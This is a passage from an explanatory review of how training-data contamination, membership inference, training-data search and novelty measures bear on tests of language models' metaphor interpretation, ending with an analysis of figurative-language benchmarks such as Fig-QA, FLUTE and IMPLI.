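Next they had GPT-4o reword 100 questions, either with a plain paraphrase or by describing the key things indirectly instead of naming them. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 54.5% on the indirect versions. This could mean that the models had relied on familiar wording, or just that the indirect questions were harder. The drop also varied widely between models. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 percentage points, while GPT-4o lost none.

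In the third probe, the models had to restore a hidden part of each question, either a wrong answer option or the longest word in the question. A question counted as memorized if a model restored the word exactly or at least half of the option. On average, 72.5% of the questions met this criterion.

That figure is probably much too high. Reddy M and Karmakar compare it with the success rate of picking words at random, but someone who has never seen a question can often supply a missing word from context. Restoring a wrong option exactly is better evidence, and it happened 14.2% of the time, though even a wrong option can sometimes be guessed, as when the other options are 10, 20 and 30. DeepSeek-R1's results also look like a scoring fault. It got 29.2% of the original questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%, and it never restored a word or an option exactly.

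Measured contamination of the same questions was 13.8% or 72.5%, depending on the probe. The first probe measures whether a question is on the web, and the second measures whether a model can guess its parts. Neither measures whether the question was in the training data. Guessing would be a bigger problem with metaphors, because a model that restores an apt source may have worked out what fits instead of recalling it.

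### Membership inference

Membership inference estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call such methods attacks because they first studied them as threats to privacy.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the text, which is the average surprisal of its tokens. For a text x with n tokens,

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

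where the sum runs over all the tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen it. But plain, predictable sentences have a low loss whether or not the model has seen them. A reference-based attack tries to correct for this by subtracting the loss that a second model gives to the same text.

Min-K% Prob, which comes from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), uses only the tokens that the model found least likely:

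Min-K%(x) = −(1/m) × Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

The sum runs over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and m is the number of those tokens. The reasoning is that a text outside the training data will usually contain a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, while a text in the training data will contain fewer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six words of "A cemetery is a sad theatre" have surprisals of 2, 9, 2, 2, 7 and 8. The loss is their average, 5. With K at 20, the value that Duan and colleagues used, Min-K% keeps only the most surprising word, "cemetery", so the score is 9. That word is surprising because almost anything can follow "A" at the start of a sentence, so its surprisal is not evidence of whether the model knows the metaphor.

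Researchers usually grade an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the attack rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen text from outside it. A perfect attack scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Duan and colleagues tested five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters, using excerpts of roughly 100 to 200 words. None scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. The table gives their results for the largest model on Wikipedia articles, first with unseen articles from the same period as the seen ones and then with newer unseen articles.

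| Attack | Unseen articles from the same period (AUC) | Unseen articles from after the cutoff (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference-based | 0.579 | 0.796 |

As the second column of results shows, early reports were so encouraging because they compared old seen texts with new unseen ones, which an attack can separate by detecting new names and topics. Duan and colleagues set a threshold at which the reference-based attack wrongly flagged 10% of papers from June 2023, and it then wrongly flagged 37.3% of unseen papers from the training period. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that on some of these flawed test sets, "blind" methods that never consult the model do far better than the published attacks.

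The attacks may have been too weak. Hayes and colleagues tested this with one of the strongest known methods. They trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of text, so that some models had seen any given text and others had not, and then checked which group the target model resembled. The targets had between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters and, as is common with large models, saw each text once. The best AUC was 0.699, and for the largest model it was only 0.553. Repetition made texts easier to detect. Over ten passes through the data, the AUC for one model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. This helps with phrases that recur throughout the training data, but a little-known metaphor is unlikely to recur that often.

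Results had not changed much by October 2026. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen texts, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, so a badly matched comparison set can produce very misleading results.

### Why one short sentence carries so little signal

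All those attacks used at least a paragraph or so of text. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on both shorter and longer texts. These are their AUCs for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Amount of text | Scientific papers | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence (43 tokens on average) | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| One paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
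| One document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

The attack did no better than chance on single sentences, which were several times as long as "A cemetery is a sad theatre".

A simple model shows why length matters so much. Suppose that having seen a text lowers the surprisal of each token by an average of δ, while surprisal varies from token to token with a standard deviation of σ for all sorts of other reasons. Averaging over n tokens reduces that variation by a factor of √n, so the gap between seen and unseen texts, measured in standard deviations, is

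d = √n × δ/σ

If the scores are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ/σ is 0.01, a made-up value for a text that the model saw once among trillions of tokens, then six tokens give an AUC of 0.507, 600 give 0.57 and 60,000 give 0.96. Real tokens are not independent, so real attacks improve more slowly as the text gets longer.

The line between seen and unseen text is also unclear when the text is short. "Love is radiance" might be absent from the training data while "love is radiant", "her love was radiance itself" and many other sentences about love and light are present.

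The usual remedy is to pool evidence over many items. *Excess Separability* (2026) sums up earlier work by describing individual membership as "close to undetectable" and testing a whole dataset as much easier. But the 55 Serbian metaphors together come to perhaps 400 tokens, fewer than in one of Puerto and colleagues' paragraphs.

However, some evidence suggests that short texts can also be detected as training data. The attack in *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention signals, which reflect how strongly the model links each token to earlier ones, and it worked better on shorter sequences than on longer ones. But it needs access to the model's internals, so an outsider couldn't use it on GPT-4. Puerto and colleagues also detected single sentences from fine-tuning data that consisted of worked examples of reasoning. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining data, so each example has a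 larger effect on the model.

An illustrative calculation shows how little a weak attack would have added to the Serbian study. Suppose there is a 34.5% chance that GPT-4 saw any given item, borrowing the share with a web match. Suppose also that an attack flags 5% of the items that the model has seen and 4% of those it hasn't. By Bayes' rule,

P(seen | flag) = (0.345 × 0.05) / (0.345 × 0.05 + 0.655 × 0.04) ≈ 0.40

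P(seen | no flag) = (0.345 × 0.95) / (0.345 × 0.95 + 0.655 × 0.96) ≈ 0.34

The attack would flag two or three of the 55 metaphors. A flag raises the probability that a metaphor was in the training data from 34.5% to about 40%, and the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 34%. To lower the probability for an unflagged metaphor to 5%, an attack with the same false-alarm rate would have to flag about 90% of the metaphors that were in the training data. No attack on pretraining data comes close to that for single sentences.

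### Searching the training data itself

A few models have published training data, so researchers can search it for a metaphor instead of inferring whether it was there. The data is so large that searching it is difficult, but *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that can look up a phrase of any length in trillions of tokens.

It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. In the text "love is radiance and love is blind", alphabetical sorting puts the position where "love is blind" starts directly before the one where "love is radiance and" starts. In a large collection, all occurrences of "love is radiance" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the engine can find them by repeatedly halving the search range. For 4.6 trillion tokens, that takes roughly 42 halvings.

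The Allen Institute for AI used this engine to build a tool that traces what its OLMo models write back to their training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the tool searches all 3.2 billion documents used to train the largest OLMo 2 model, including the fine-tuning data, and handles a typical response in about 4.5 seconds. A Google search, by contrast, may omit results for efficiency or profit. In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the line "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction.

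OLMoTrace starts from a model's response and highlights only the longer and more unusual matches with the training data. To check a test item, a researcher would therefore query the infini-gram index for the metaphor itself. Running OLMoTrace on the model's *interpretation* would be a useful second check, because it could reveal that a phrase about melancholy stages, for example, also appears in an essay in the training data. A match would not prove that the model had copied the phrase, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes of the response.

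If the index returns no matches, the exact wording was absent from the training data. None of the other methods can establish that for a text older than the cutoff. The search matches tokens, so variants in capitalization and punctuation are worth searching too. The result holds only for models whose training data is public, such as OLMo. The strongest models' data is not public, and a search of OLMo's data can't show what was in GPT-4's.

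### Exact absence and near variants

Even a perfect search for exact wording cannot fully establish that a metaphor was absent from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured what such a search misses in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. One model did so for more than 150,000 passages. The researchers then removed every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

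The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues looked up some of these passages and, for each one, found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. Under their strictest filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1% of the passages, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The experiment shows that whether a passage counts as "not in the data" depends heavily on how one defines a match. The researchers found no case of what they call creative generalization, so the experiment does not show that the models invented text that was absent from their training data.

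*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the procedure with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

In a second experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took recent texts that the models could not have seen and made as many as 2,000 garbled copies of each, for instance by replacing about half of the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on such copies of one text, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original verbatim. Well-known lines of poetry circulate in misquotations, excerpts and rival translations rather than randomly garbled copies, but a search for the exact line would still miss many of these variants.

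Membership inference does no better with variants of training texts. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase texts from a model's training data and ran two membership inference attacks on the paraphrases. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts as training data, the attacks flagged at most 1.7% of the paraphrases, so the paraphrases looked less familiar than new text.

Finding near variants requires a search by meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues, whose study of programming problems found that such duplicates were widespread, used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They applied it to all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, retrieved the closest matches to each problem, and had a language model judge which were true duplicates. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems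 had a duplicate as their closest match, but 76% had one among their top 100 matches. All the standard filters combined removed just 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Filters can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, were in Olmo's fine-tuning data word for word, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

The same kind of search could look for cemeteries and theatres together, in any wording, but it would first need a definition of a duplicate metaphor. For Spiesberger and colleagues, a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. A natural equivalent is to call two metaphors duplicates if a good explanation of one would pass as an explanation of the other. By that standard, "The graveyard is a playhouse of grief" duplicates the Serbian metaphor. "All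 the world's a stage" duplicates perhaps half of it, and it is unclear how much overlap should count.

Exact matching also misses translations and paraphrases, as Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale*. Singh deliberately exposed models to test information and found that the resulting gains largely survived rewording. The Serbian metaphors are a clear example of the translation problem, since every English item was translated from a Serbian line. Serbian schools teach several of the poets, including Branko Radičević and Desanka Maksimović, so essays that explain their imagery may well be online in Serbian. A Google search for the English sentence would not find such an essay, and a test of whether GPT-4 can recite the missing lines would not reveal that it had learned from one. Only OpenAI could rule this out, by searching GPT-4's training data in both languages.

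## Do novelty ratings or a model's surprisal show what is new to it?

Most researchers can't search a model's training data, but they can easily measure novelty in two other ways. They can ask people how novel a metaphor seems, or use surprisal to measure how improbable its words are to the model. Studies of thousands of metaphors have found that the two measures agree moderately, and much of that agreement seems to come from how common the words are.

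### How people rate novelty

Most of this work uses the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, 186,673 words of fiction, news, academic writing and conversation in which annotators marked every metaphorical word. Momen and colleagues describe two later projects that labelled these words for novelty.

In 2018 Erik-Lân Do Dinh, Hannah Wieland and Iryna Gurevych used best-worst scaling on the corpus's 15,155 metaphorical content words (words such as nouns and verbs, as opposed to "of" or "the"). Online workers saw four sentences at a time, each with a metaphorical word, and picked the most novel metaphor and the most conventional one. Each word appeared in six such comparisons. In the simplest version of the method,

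score = (times picked as most novel − times picked as most conventional) / times shown

so scores run from −1 to +1. Do Dinh and colleagues counted a metaphor as novel if it scored at least 0.5, and 353 of the 15,155 did.

A high score means only that people found a metaphor newer than the others they saw with it, and some of the results are odd. "Prying" in "prying eyes" (0.588) and "struggled" in "Struggled with it a little" (0.552) count as novel, while "arrested" in "The arrested water shone and danced" (0.417), from a novel by A. S. Byatt, counts as conventional.

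In 2024 Sebastian Reimann and Tatjana Scheffler used dictionaries instead. They counted a metaphor as novel if the dictionary did not list the meaning the word had in its sentence. They checked 1,160 metaphors that earlier annotations had suggested might be novel, and labelled 409 content words as novel. "Struggled" is conventional by this method. "Pilgrimage", in a newspaper's travel headline, is also conventional, although the raters had found it novel. "Crests", in a sentence about resistance coming in crests, counts as novel even though the raters had found it conventional.

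A third method is to ask people how often they hear an expression. In *Language Models and the Magic of Metaphor*, Mazzoli, Suozzi and Lebani (2025) had people rate 140 metaphors from Italian parliamentary debates this way, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Demographic explosion" averaged 4.86, while a deputy's remark that the Italian Republic was becoming a mosquito coil for businesses averaged 2.40.

All of these methods measure how new a metaphor is to people, whether raters or dictionary writers. "Prying eyes" is a stock phrase that any large collection of English text will contain many times, however novel raters found it. The Amsterdam corpus is also public, so a recent model may have trained on the sentences that people rated as novel.

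### Comparing the ratings with surprisal

Surprisal at least comes from the model itself. Momen and colleagues measured it for the metaphorical words in four datasets, using 16 variants of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (models from 2019 to 2024). Two of the datasets were the Amsterdam corpus, once with each kind of label. GPT-4o wrote the 200 sentences in the third.

The fourth came from a 2009 study of brain responses by Vicky Lai, Tim Curran and Lise Menn. It has 104 pairs of sentences, and each pair has a conventional and a novel sentence that end in the same word. One pair is "Upon hearing the news my spirits sank" (conventional) and "Upon having the data my prediction sank" (novel). For the smallest GPT-2 model, the surprisal of "sank" was 4.4 in the first sentence and 10.3 in the second.

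The correlation between surprisal and the corpus novelty ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.42 across the ten base models (those not fine-tuned to follow instructions). Surprisal therefore accounted for roughly 10% to 18% of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation).

Larger models did worse on the corpus and better on the paired sentences. The last column of the table is the AUC as a percentage, which here is the chance that a novel sentence has higher surprisal than a conventional one.

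| Model | Correlation with corpus ratings | Novel sentence has higher surprisal (Lai's sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.419 | 64% |
| GPT-2, largest | 0.373 | 71% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.345 | 73% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.314 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.384 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.316 | 75% |

A word's ordinary surprisal depends only on the words before it. This is a drawback with "the arrested water", where "water" makes "arrested" a metaphor but comes after it. Momen and colleagues therefore tried what they call cloze-surprisal. They gave the model the sentence with the metaphorical word blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, and measured the word's surprisal in the second copy, when the model had already processed the rest of the sentence.

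This method raised the best correlation with the corpus ratings from 0.42 to 0.50, but it made all the GPT-2 models worse on the constructed sentences. It also helped no more with words near the start of a sentence than with those near the end, although early words are missing the most context. So it isn't clear why the method works when it does.

### Rare words look like new metaphors

Word frequency explains much of this pattern. Momen and Zarrieß used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text. The rarity of each metaphorical word in general English had a correlation of 0.66 with the novelty ratings, and its rarity in Pythia's training data had a correlation of 0.63. For surprisal, the correlation was 0.45 with the smallest model and 0.31 with the largest.

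They also tested 154 saved copies of the smallest model from different points in its training. Surprisal came closest to word frequency as a predictor of the novelty ratings after only 128 of 143,000 training steps, when its correlation with the ratings reached 0.62. But at that step surprisal was almost a measure of frequency, as its correlation with the rarity of words in the training data so far was 0.95. The model had presumably learned which words are common but little about how they combine. With more training, surprisal tracked frequency less closely, and its correlation with the ratings fell to about 0.45.

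The reason surprisal and frequency are so entangled is visible if surprisal is split into two parts:

−log p(word | context) = −log p(word) − log [p(word | context) / p(word)]

A word's surprisal depends on how rare the word is in general and how much the context raises its probability. Suppose that one word makes up a millionth of all text, and its context makes it a thousand times likelier than usual. Another word makes up a thousandth of all text, and its context makes no difference. Both have a probability of 1/1,000 and so a surprisal of 6.9 nats. Anyone who treats surprisal as novelty would call them equally new, even though the context suggests only the first.

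A word's rarity may be a fair clue to a metaphor's novelty as well as a confound, if writers who create new metaphors also tend to choose rarer words. The corpus can't show whether they do, because its novel and conventional metaphors mostly use different words.

Each pair of Lai's sentences ends in the same word, so that word's rarity can't explain a difference in surprisal within the pair. Surprisal was still higher for the novel sentence up to about three-quarters of the time, so it carries some information about novelty beyond rarity. The effect of rarity would also explain why model size has opposite effects. Momen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Byung-Doh Oh, Shisen Yue and William Schuler, who argue that large models predict rare words better than people do. That would weaken the link between surprisal and novelty ratings that partly follow rarity. When rarity is equal, only the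 context matters, and larger models use it better.

Still, the labels on Lai's sentences show what is new to people, not necessarily what is new to a model. Surprisal measures how hard a word is for the model to predict, but a word can be hard to predict even in an ordinary sentence. Wang (2022), in *Normed dataset for novel metaphors, novel similes, literal and anomalous sentences*, asked Chinese speakers to supply the last word of sentences such as "Desire is a ___". They gave the intended word ("toothpaste") 0.06% of the time for novel metaphors and 3.38% of the time for literal sentences such as "This commodity is a toothpaste". People rarely predicted the word in either case, even though the literal sentences use language in an ordinary way.

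A low surprisal also does not show that a model has seen a sentence, as the results of membership inference on single sentences make clear. Pythia's training data is public, so a researcher could search it for the metaphors, but Momen and Zarrieß counted only the individual words in them.

The same confound can affect tests of accuracy. In *An analysis of language models for metaphor recognition*, Neidlein, Wiesenbach and Markert (2020) found that systems for spotting metaphors did substantially worse on unconventional ones and also struggled with rarer words. If the unconventional metaphors in a test use rarer words, a lower score on them could come from the unconventional meaning or from the rarity of the words.

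### Separating new metaphors from nonsense

New metaphors and meaningless sentences are both usually improbable. If we can't distinguish them by surprisal, a high value may mean only that a sentence is strange.

Pedinotti, Di Palma and colleagues (2021), in *A howling success or a working sea?*, studied this with BERT, an early language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They collected 47 conventional and 53 creative metaphors and matched each with a literal sentence and a nonsense sentence of the same structure. "I could almost taste victory", for example, went with "I could almost wash victory". They then hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden words:

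score(sentence) = Σ log p(word | all the other words)

Twenty people also rated how meaningful each sentence was, from 1 to 7.

| Type of sentence | People's average rating | BERT's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 5.45 | −3.01 |
| Conventional metaphor | 4.86 | −3.62 |
| Creative metaphor | 3.69 | −4.10 |
| Nonsense | 2.70 | −4.96 |

BERT's scores put the four types in the same order as people did, and the gap between the average scores for creative metaphors and nonsense was statistically reliable. But no single cutoff would separate all the metaphors from all the nonsense. For example, "A smile is an ambassador" scored −6.02, which is better than its nonsense partner, "A smile is a fishing man" (−6.89), but worse than the average for nonsense.

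Griciūtė, Tanti and Donatelli (2022), in *On the Cusp of Comprehensibility*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell metaphors from nonsense. They made much of the nonsense by altering real metaphors, for instance turning "Her orders were a sharp bark" into "His orders were a sharp crust". The model reached 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 88% when they enlarged the dataset, but the added nonsense came from another collection and included sentences such as "Our homework buys more sky". The added nonsense was much less probable than the rest, so the larger test may have been easier.

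Griciūtė and colleagues also tried a simple classifier that counts words and ignores their order. It was right 22.5% of the time, and they took this as a sign that counting words isn't enough. But guessing would give about 50%, so a classifier that is wrong this often has picked up a pattern. Reversing its answers would give 77.5%, slightly better than RoBERTa's 75%. This is probably because the nonsense reused the metaphors' words, so a word that appeared in a metaphor during training tended to appear in nonsense during the test, and vice versa. RoBERTa could have picked up this pattern too. Griciūtė and colleagues themselves warn that accidental features of the sentences may explain RoBERTa's success.

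Asking a model directly is a different test from measuring its probabilities. In *How Are Metaphors Processed by Language Models?*, Boisson, Ushio and colleagues (2024) gave models sets of three sentences with the same ending, such as "These marks are bruises", "Failures are bruises" and "Bottles are bruises", and asked which was literal, which was metaphorical and which was anomalous. GPT-4 labelled 91.4% of the sentences correctly and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters labelled 89% correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. All eight models tested confused metaphors with anomalies more often than any other pair of labels.

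That is a much better result than BERT's, but the task was also easier because the models saw all three sentences together and could compare them. They may also have had a shortcut, because in many published examples of such sets the metaphor has an abstract subject and the anomaly a concrete one. The metaphors call failures bruises and desire a toothpaste, while the anomalies are about bottles and a muddy puddle. A system could do well on these examples without interpreting them if it labelled every sentence that pairs an abstract subject with a concrete noun as a metaphor. In Wang's dataset, the metaphors also came from poems and other published texts, while the experimenter made up the anomalies, so a model might have seen the metaphors in training.

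### Why a test needs meaningless items

If a test contains only good metaphors and asks a model whether each one makes sense, a model that always says yes gets full marks. Asking "What does this mean?" causes the same problem less obviously, because the question implies that there is a meaning to find.

Riccardi and Desai (2023), in *The Two Word Test*, showed how much this can matter. Their test uses pairs of nouns, most of them not metaphorical. About 150 people had rated how meaningful the pairs were, and many of the nonsense pairs were sensible ones in reverse order, such as "ball beach". Riccardi and Desai asked three models of April 2023 to label each pair as "makes sense" or "nonsense". They summarized the results with d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

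d′ = z(share of sensible pairs accepted) − z(share of nonsense pairs accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. One can estimate the shares from d′ and a second published figure, which measures how readily each model said "makes sense".

| Model (April 2023) | Sensible pairs accepted | Nonsense pairs accepted | d′ |
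|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 77% | 57% | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 75% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 1.79 |

On the sensible pairs alone, GPT-3.5 would have beaten GPT-4 by 93% to 75%. Including the nonsense pairs reverses the ranking, because GPT-3.5 accepted three-quarters of those as well. Both models are long out of date, and these results don't show how current ones would perform, but any test without meaningless items could overrate a model that accepts nonsense.

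Writing such items is difficult. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five datasets of supposedly nonsensical or impossible sentences, including Griciūtė and colleagues' dataset, and found that people judged only 45.5% of them to be pure nonsense. "The date was a bus", a sentence from Griciūtė and colleagues' dataset, could easily describe a slow, overcrowded evening.

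Olsen and Padó also asked two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to describe a context in which each sentence would make sense. With these contexts, the share of sentences that people judged to be pure nonsense fell to 24.5%. Two people had rated "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" 1 out of 7 for making sense, but the rating rose to 6 after Llama described lightning that made the objects in a portrait appear to run. But neither model found a convincing context for "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall".

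Some of the contexts presented inventions as fact. One explained "Small bush wins no more" as a colloquial expression from poker, but Olsen and Padó found no trace of it online. If the test had required only interpretations, a marker who didn't know poker might have accepted this one.

The models were following the prompt, which had asked for a context. When Olsen and Padó asked them to rate how much sense the sentences made without one, both gave lower ratings than people did, and Llama's most common rating was 1. The same model can therefore supply a meaning for a sentence and also rate it as nonsense, so a test that only asks for a meaning would miss the low rating.

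Human judgments are not a very reliable standard here either. Olsen and Padó's raters agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When people disagree about whether a sentence is meaningless, a model that finds a meaning in it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

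## What do existing figurative-language benchmarks measure?

Most benchmarks avoid such disagreements by using only metaphors that make sense and supplying the possible answers, so that a program can mark the results. They usually test natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. For example, "He absorbed the costs for the accident" entails that he paid them, but not that he absorbed sunlight after the accident.

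### Where the metaphors come from

Fig-QA is the only one of the six main English datasets that came from an attempt to collect new metaphors. For *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (2022), Liu, Cui and colleagues paid online workers 33 cents a pair to write two figurative sentences that begin alike but differ sharply in meaning, along with a literal version of each. They told the workers to avoid metaphors that appear often online or in books, and showed them three random words in case they got stuck. One pair is "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" and "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood", whose literal versions are "She was committed" and "She was uncommitted". They kept 10,256 of the 13,324 sentences and discarded the rest as unclear or badly formed.

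Being unoriginal was not a reason to discard an item from the benchmark, and some items are plainly old. "Her mind is a steel trap" is a stock phrase, and physics textbooks have long explained how an atom is like a solar system. Others, such as "The meteor was as bright as coal", were more plausibly new. The items are on the web, along with the answers for the training and development sets. The test answers are harder to get, and at least one later team could not obtain them.

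Two experts created the metaphors in Figurative-NLI by replacing the verbs in literal sentences, turning "The tax cut will help the economy" into "The tax cut will fertilize the economy". *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) used the literal sentence as the correct answer and made a wrong one by swapping its verb for an antonym. So "The company released him after many years of service" entails that the company fired him, but not that it hired him. Some of these wordings were probably new in 2021, but "release" already had the relevant sense, and the dataset is public.

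Stowe, Utama and Gurevych (2022) built *IMPLI* from sentences in an earlier metaphor dataset, a poetry collection and the Amsterdam corpus. Two graduate students in linguistics rewrote each metaphor literally, then wrote a wrong answer that kept as many of the original words as possible. For "You must adhere to the rules", the wrong answer is "You must adhere the rules to the wall". The metaphors were not new, and Stowe and colleagues say that the training data of the models they tested probably included the same or similar ones. This dataset is also public.

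*FLUTE* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2022) takes its 750 metaphors from three older sources, Figurative-NLI, IMPLI and BIG-bench (a large collection of tests for language models). GPT-3 wrote one literal sentence that agreed with each metaphor and one that contradicted it, and experts corrected the results. For example, "He absorbed the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe" is paired with a sentence in which he mentally assimilated them and another in which he "utterly decimated" them. Each pair also has a written explanation, such as that to absorb something is to take it in and make it part of yourself. All of this is public, so a model trained on web text since 2022 may have learned both the metaphors and their explanations.

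MUNCH, which Xiaoyu Tong and colleagues released in 2024, also draws on the Amsterdam corpus. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), it has more than 10,000 good paraphrases written by people and 1,500 bad ones, all openly available. The metaphors vary in novelty, but none was new when MUNCH appeared, because they come from existing texts. Few readers would notice the metaphor in one of the sentences, "The council appealed by case stated", where "petitioned" is a literal replacement for "appealed". The example appears in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025), a later study that uses both MUNCH and Fig-QA.

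Meta4XNLI, by Elisa Sanchez-Bayona and Rodrigo Agerri, also uses existing metaphors, labeling those that occur in two public inference datasets from 2018 and 2020. In one item, "The Great Depression hit California hard" does not entail "California's economy has always thrived". In another, "In some cases longer outages are needed" entails "Sometimes longer outages are needed". The metaphor in the second item is presumably "longer", which describes time as length, but the word appears in both sentences, so a model can answer correctly without interpreting it.

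The datasets borrow from each other, so an average over several of them may count some metaphors more than once. Borrowing also makes contamination harder to prevent. FLUTE contains 108 similes from Fig-QA, so a developer who removed only the Fig-QA files from a model's training data could still leave those similes in.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 on Fig-QA

Guessing would give 50% on Fig-QA. The results below are for its 1,146 test items.

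| Who answered | Year | Practice on Fig-QA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 2022 | None | 68.41% |
| RoBERTa | 2022 | 8,016 items | 90.32% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | None | 91.27% |
| Ten volunteers | 2022 | None | 94.42% |

The rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 looks enormous, but the researchers did not test the two models in the same way. Liu and colleagues never asked GPT-3 a question. They calculated how probable it found the metaphor followed by each answer, and counted the item as correct if

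P(metaphor, right answer) / [P(metaphor, right answer) + P(metaphor, wrong answer)] > 0.5

Under this method, a model can favour an answer just because it is a common sort of sentence. GPT-3 did this to a large extent. Its preferences had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the probabilities of the answers without the metaphor.

Fig-QA's paired design exposes this habit. Each answer is right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so a model that ignores the metaphor gets exactly one of the two right. When Liu and colleagues gave credit only for pairs with both answers right, people still scored 89.7% and RoBERTa 80.4%, but the second-largest version of GPT-3 scored 17.4%. Independent guesses would give 25%. (The exact figure is doubtful. A model that got 17.4% of pairs fully right could get at most 58.7% of single sentences right, and the same paper gives 65.35% for this version.)

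Ichien and colleagues, by contrast, asked GPT-4 which of the two interpretations was better. On 3.35% of the questions it replied that neither was a direct interpretation, and they counted those replies as errors. When it did choose, its accuracy works out at 94.4%, the same as the volunteers'. GPT-4 was certainly the better model, but some of the improvement may come from asking a direct question.

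GPT-4 could not have learned the answers from Fig-QA itself, because even the preprint came out in April 2022, after GPT-4's training cutoff. This is a strong argument that the model did not recall the answers for items that workers really did invent. But GPT-4 could have learned the steel trap and solar system metaphors from much older text.

Later models lack that protection. They may have trained on the public practice items even if the test answers never leaked, and RoBERTa's results suggest how much that can raise a score. RoBERTa scored 66.18% on Fig-QA after training on a different two-choice task and 90.32% after training on Fig-QA's own practice items. A current model's score of 95% would not show whether it had interpreted new metaphors, remembered old items or benefited from practice with the format.

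In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri report newer scores for some open models from 2024 and 2025: 89.48% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, 85.24% for Qwen2.5 with 72 billion and 81.58% for Gemma 3 with 27 billion. These scores are lower than GPT-4's, but the task was different. The models received one interpretation at a time and had to answer yes or no, which turned the 1,094 development items into 2,188 questions. The answers to those items had been public for years, so exposure to a benchmark evidently does not guarantee a near-perfect score on a reworked version of it.

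### Replacing the metaphors with literal sentences

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested whether models need to interpret the metaphors at all. They ran seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on all the datasets above except MUNCH, then had another language model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language and ran the tests again. If the metaphors made the questions hard, the literal versions should have been easier.

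For the larger models, the literal versions were mostly harder than the metaphors. The published averages for Qwen2.5-72B, the best model overall, are 92.11% on the metaphors and 85.85% on the literal versions, but one average leaves out Fig-QA and the other leaves out Meta4XNLI. Over all five datasets, the averages are 90.7% and 86.4%, so the gap is about four points instead of six.

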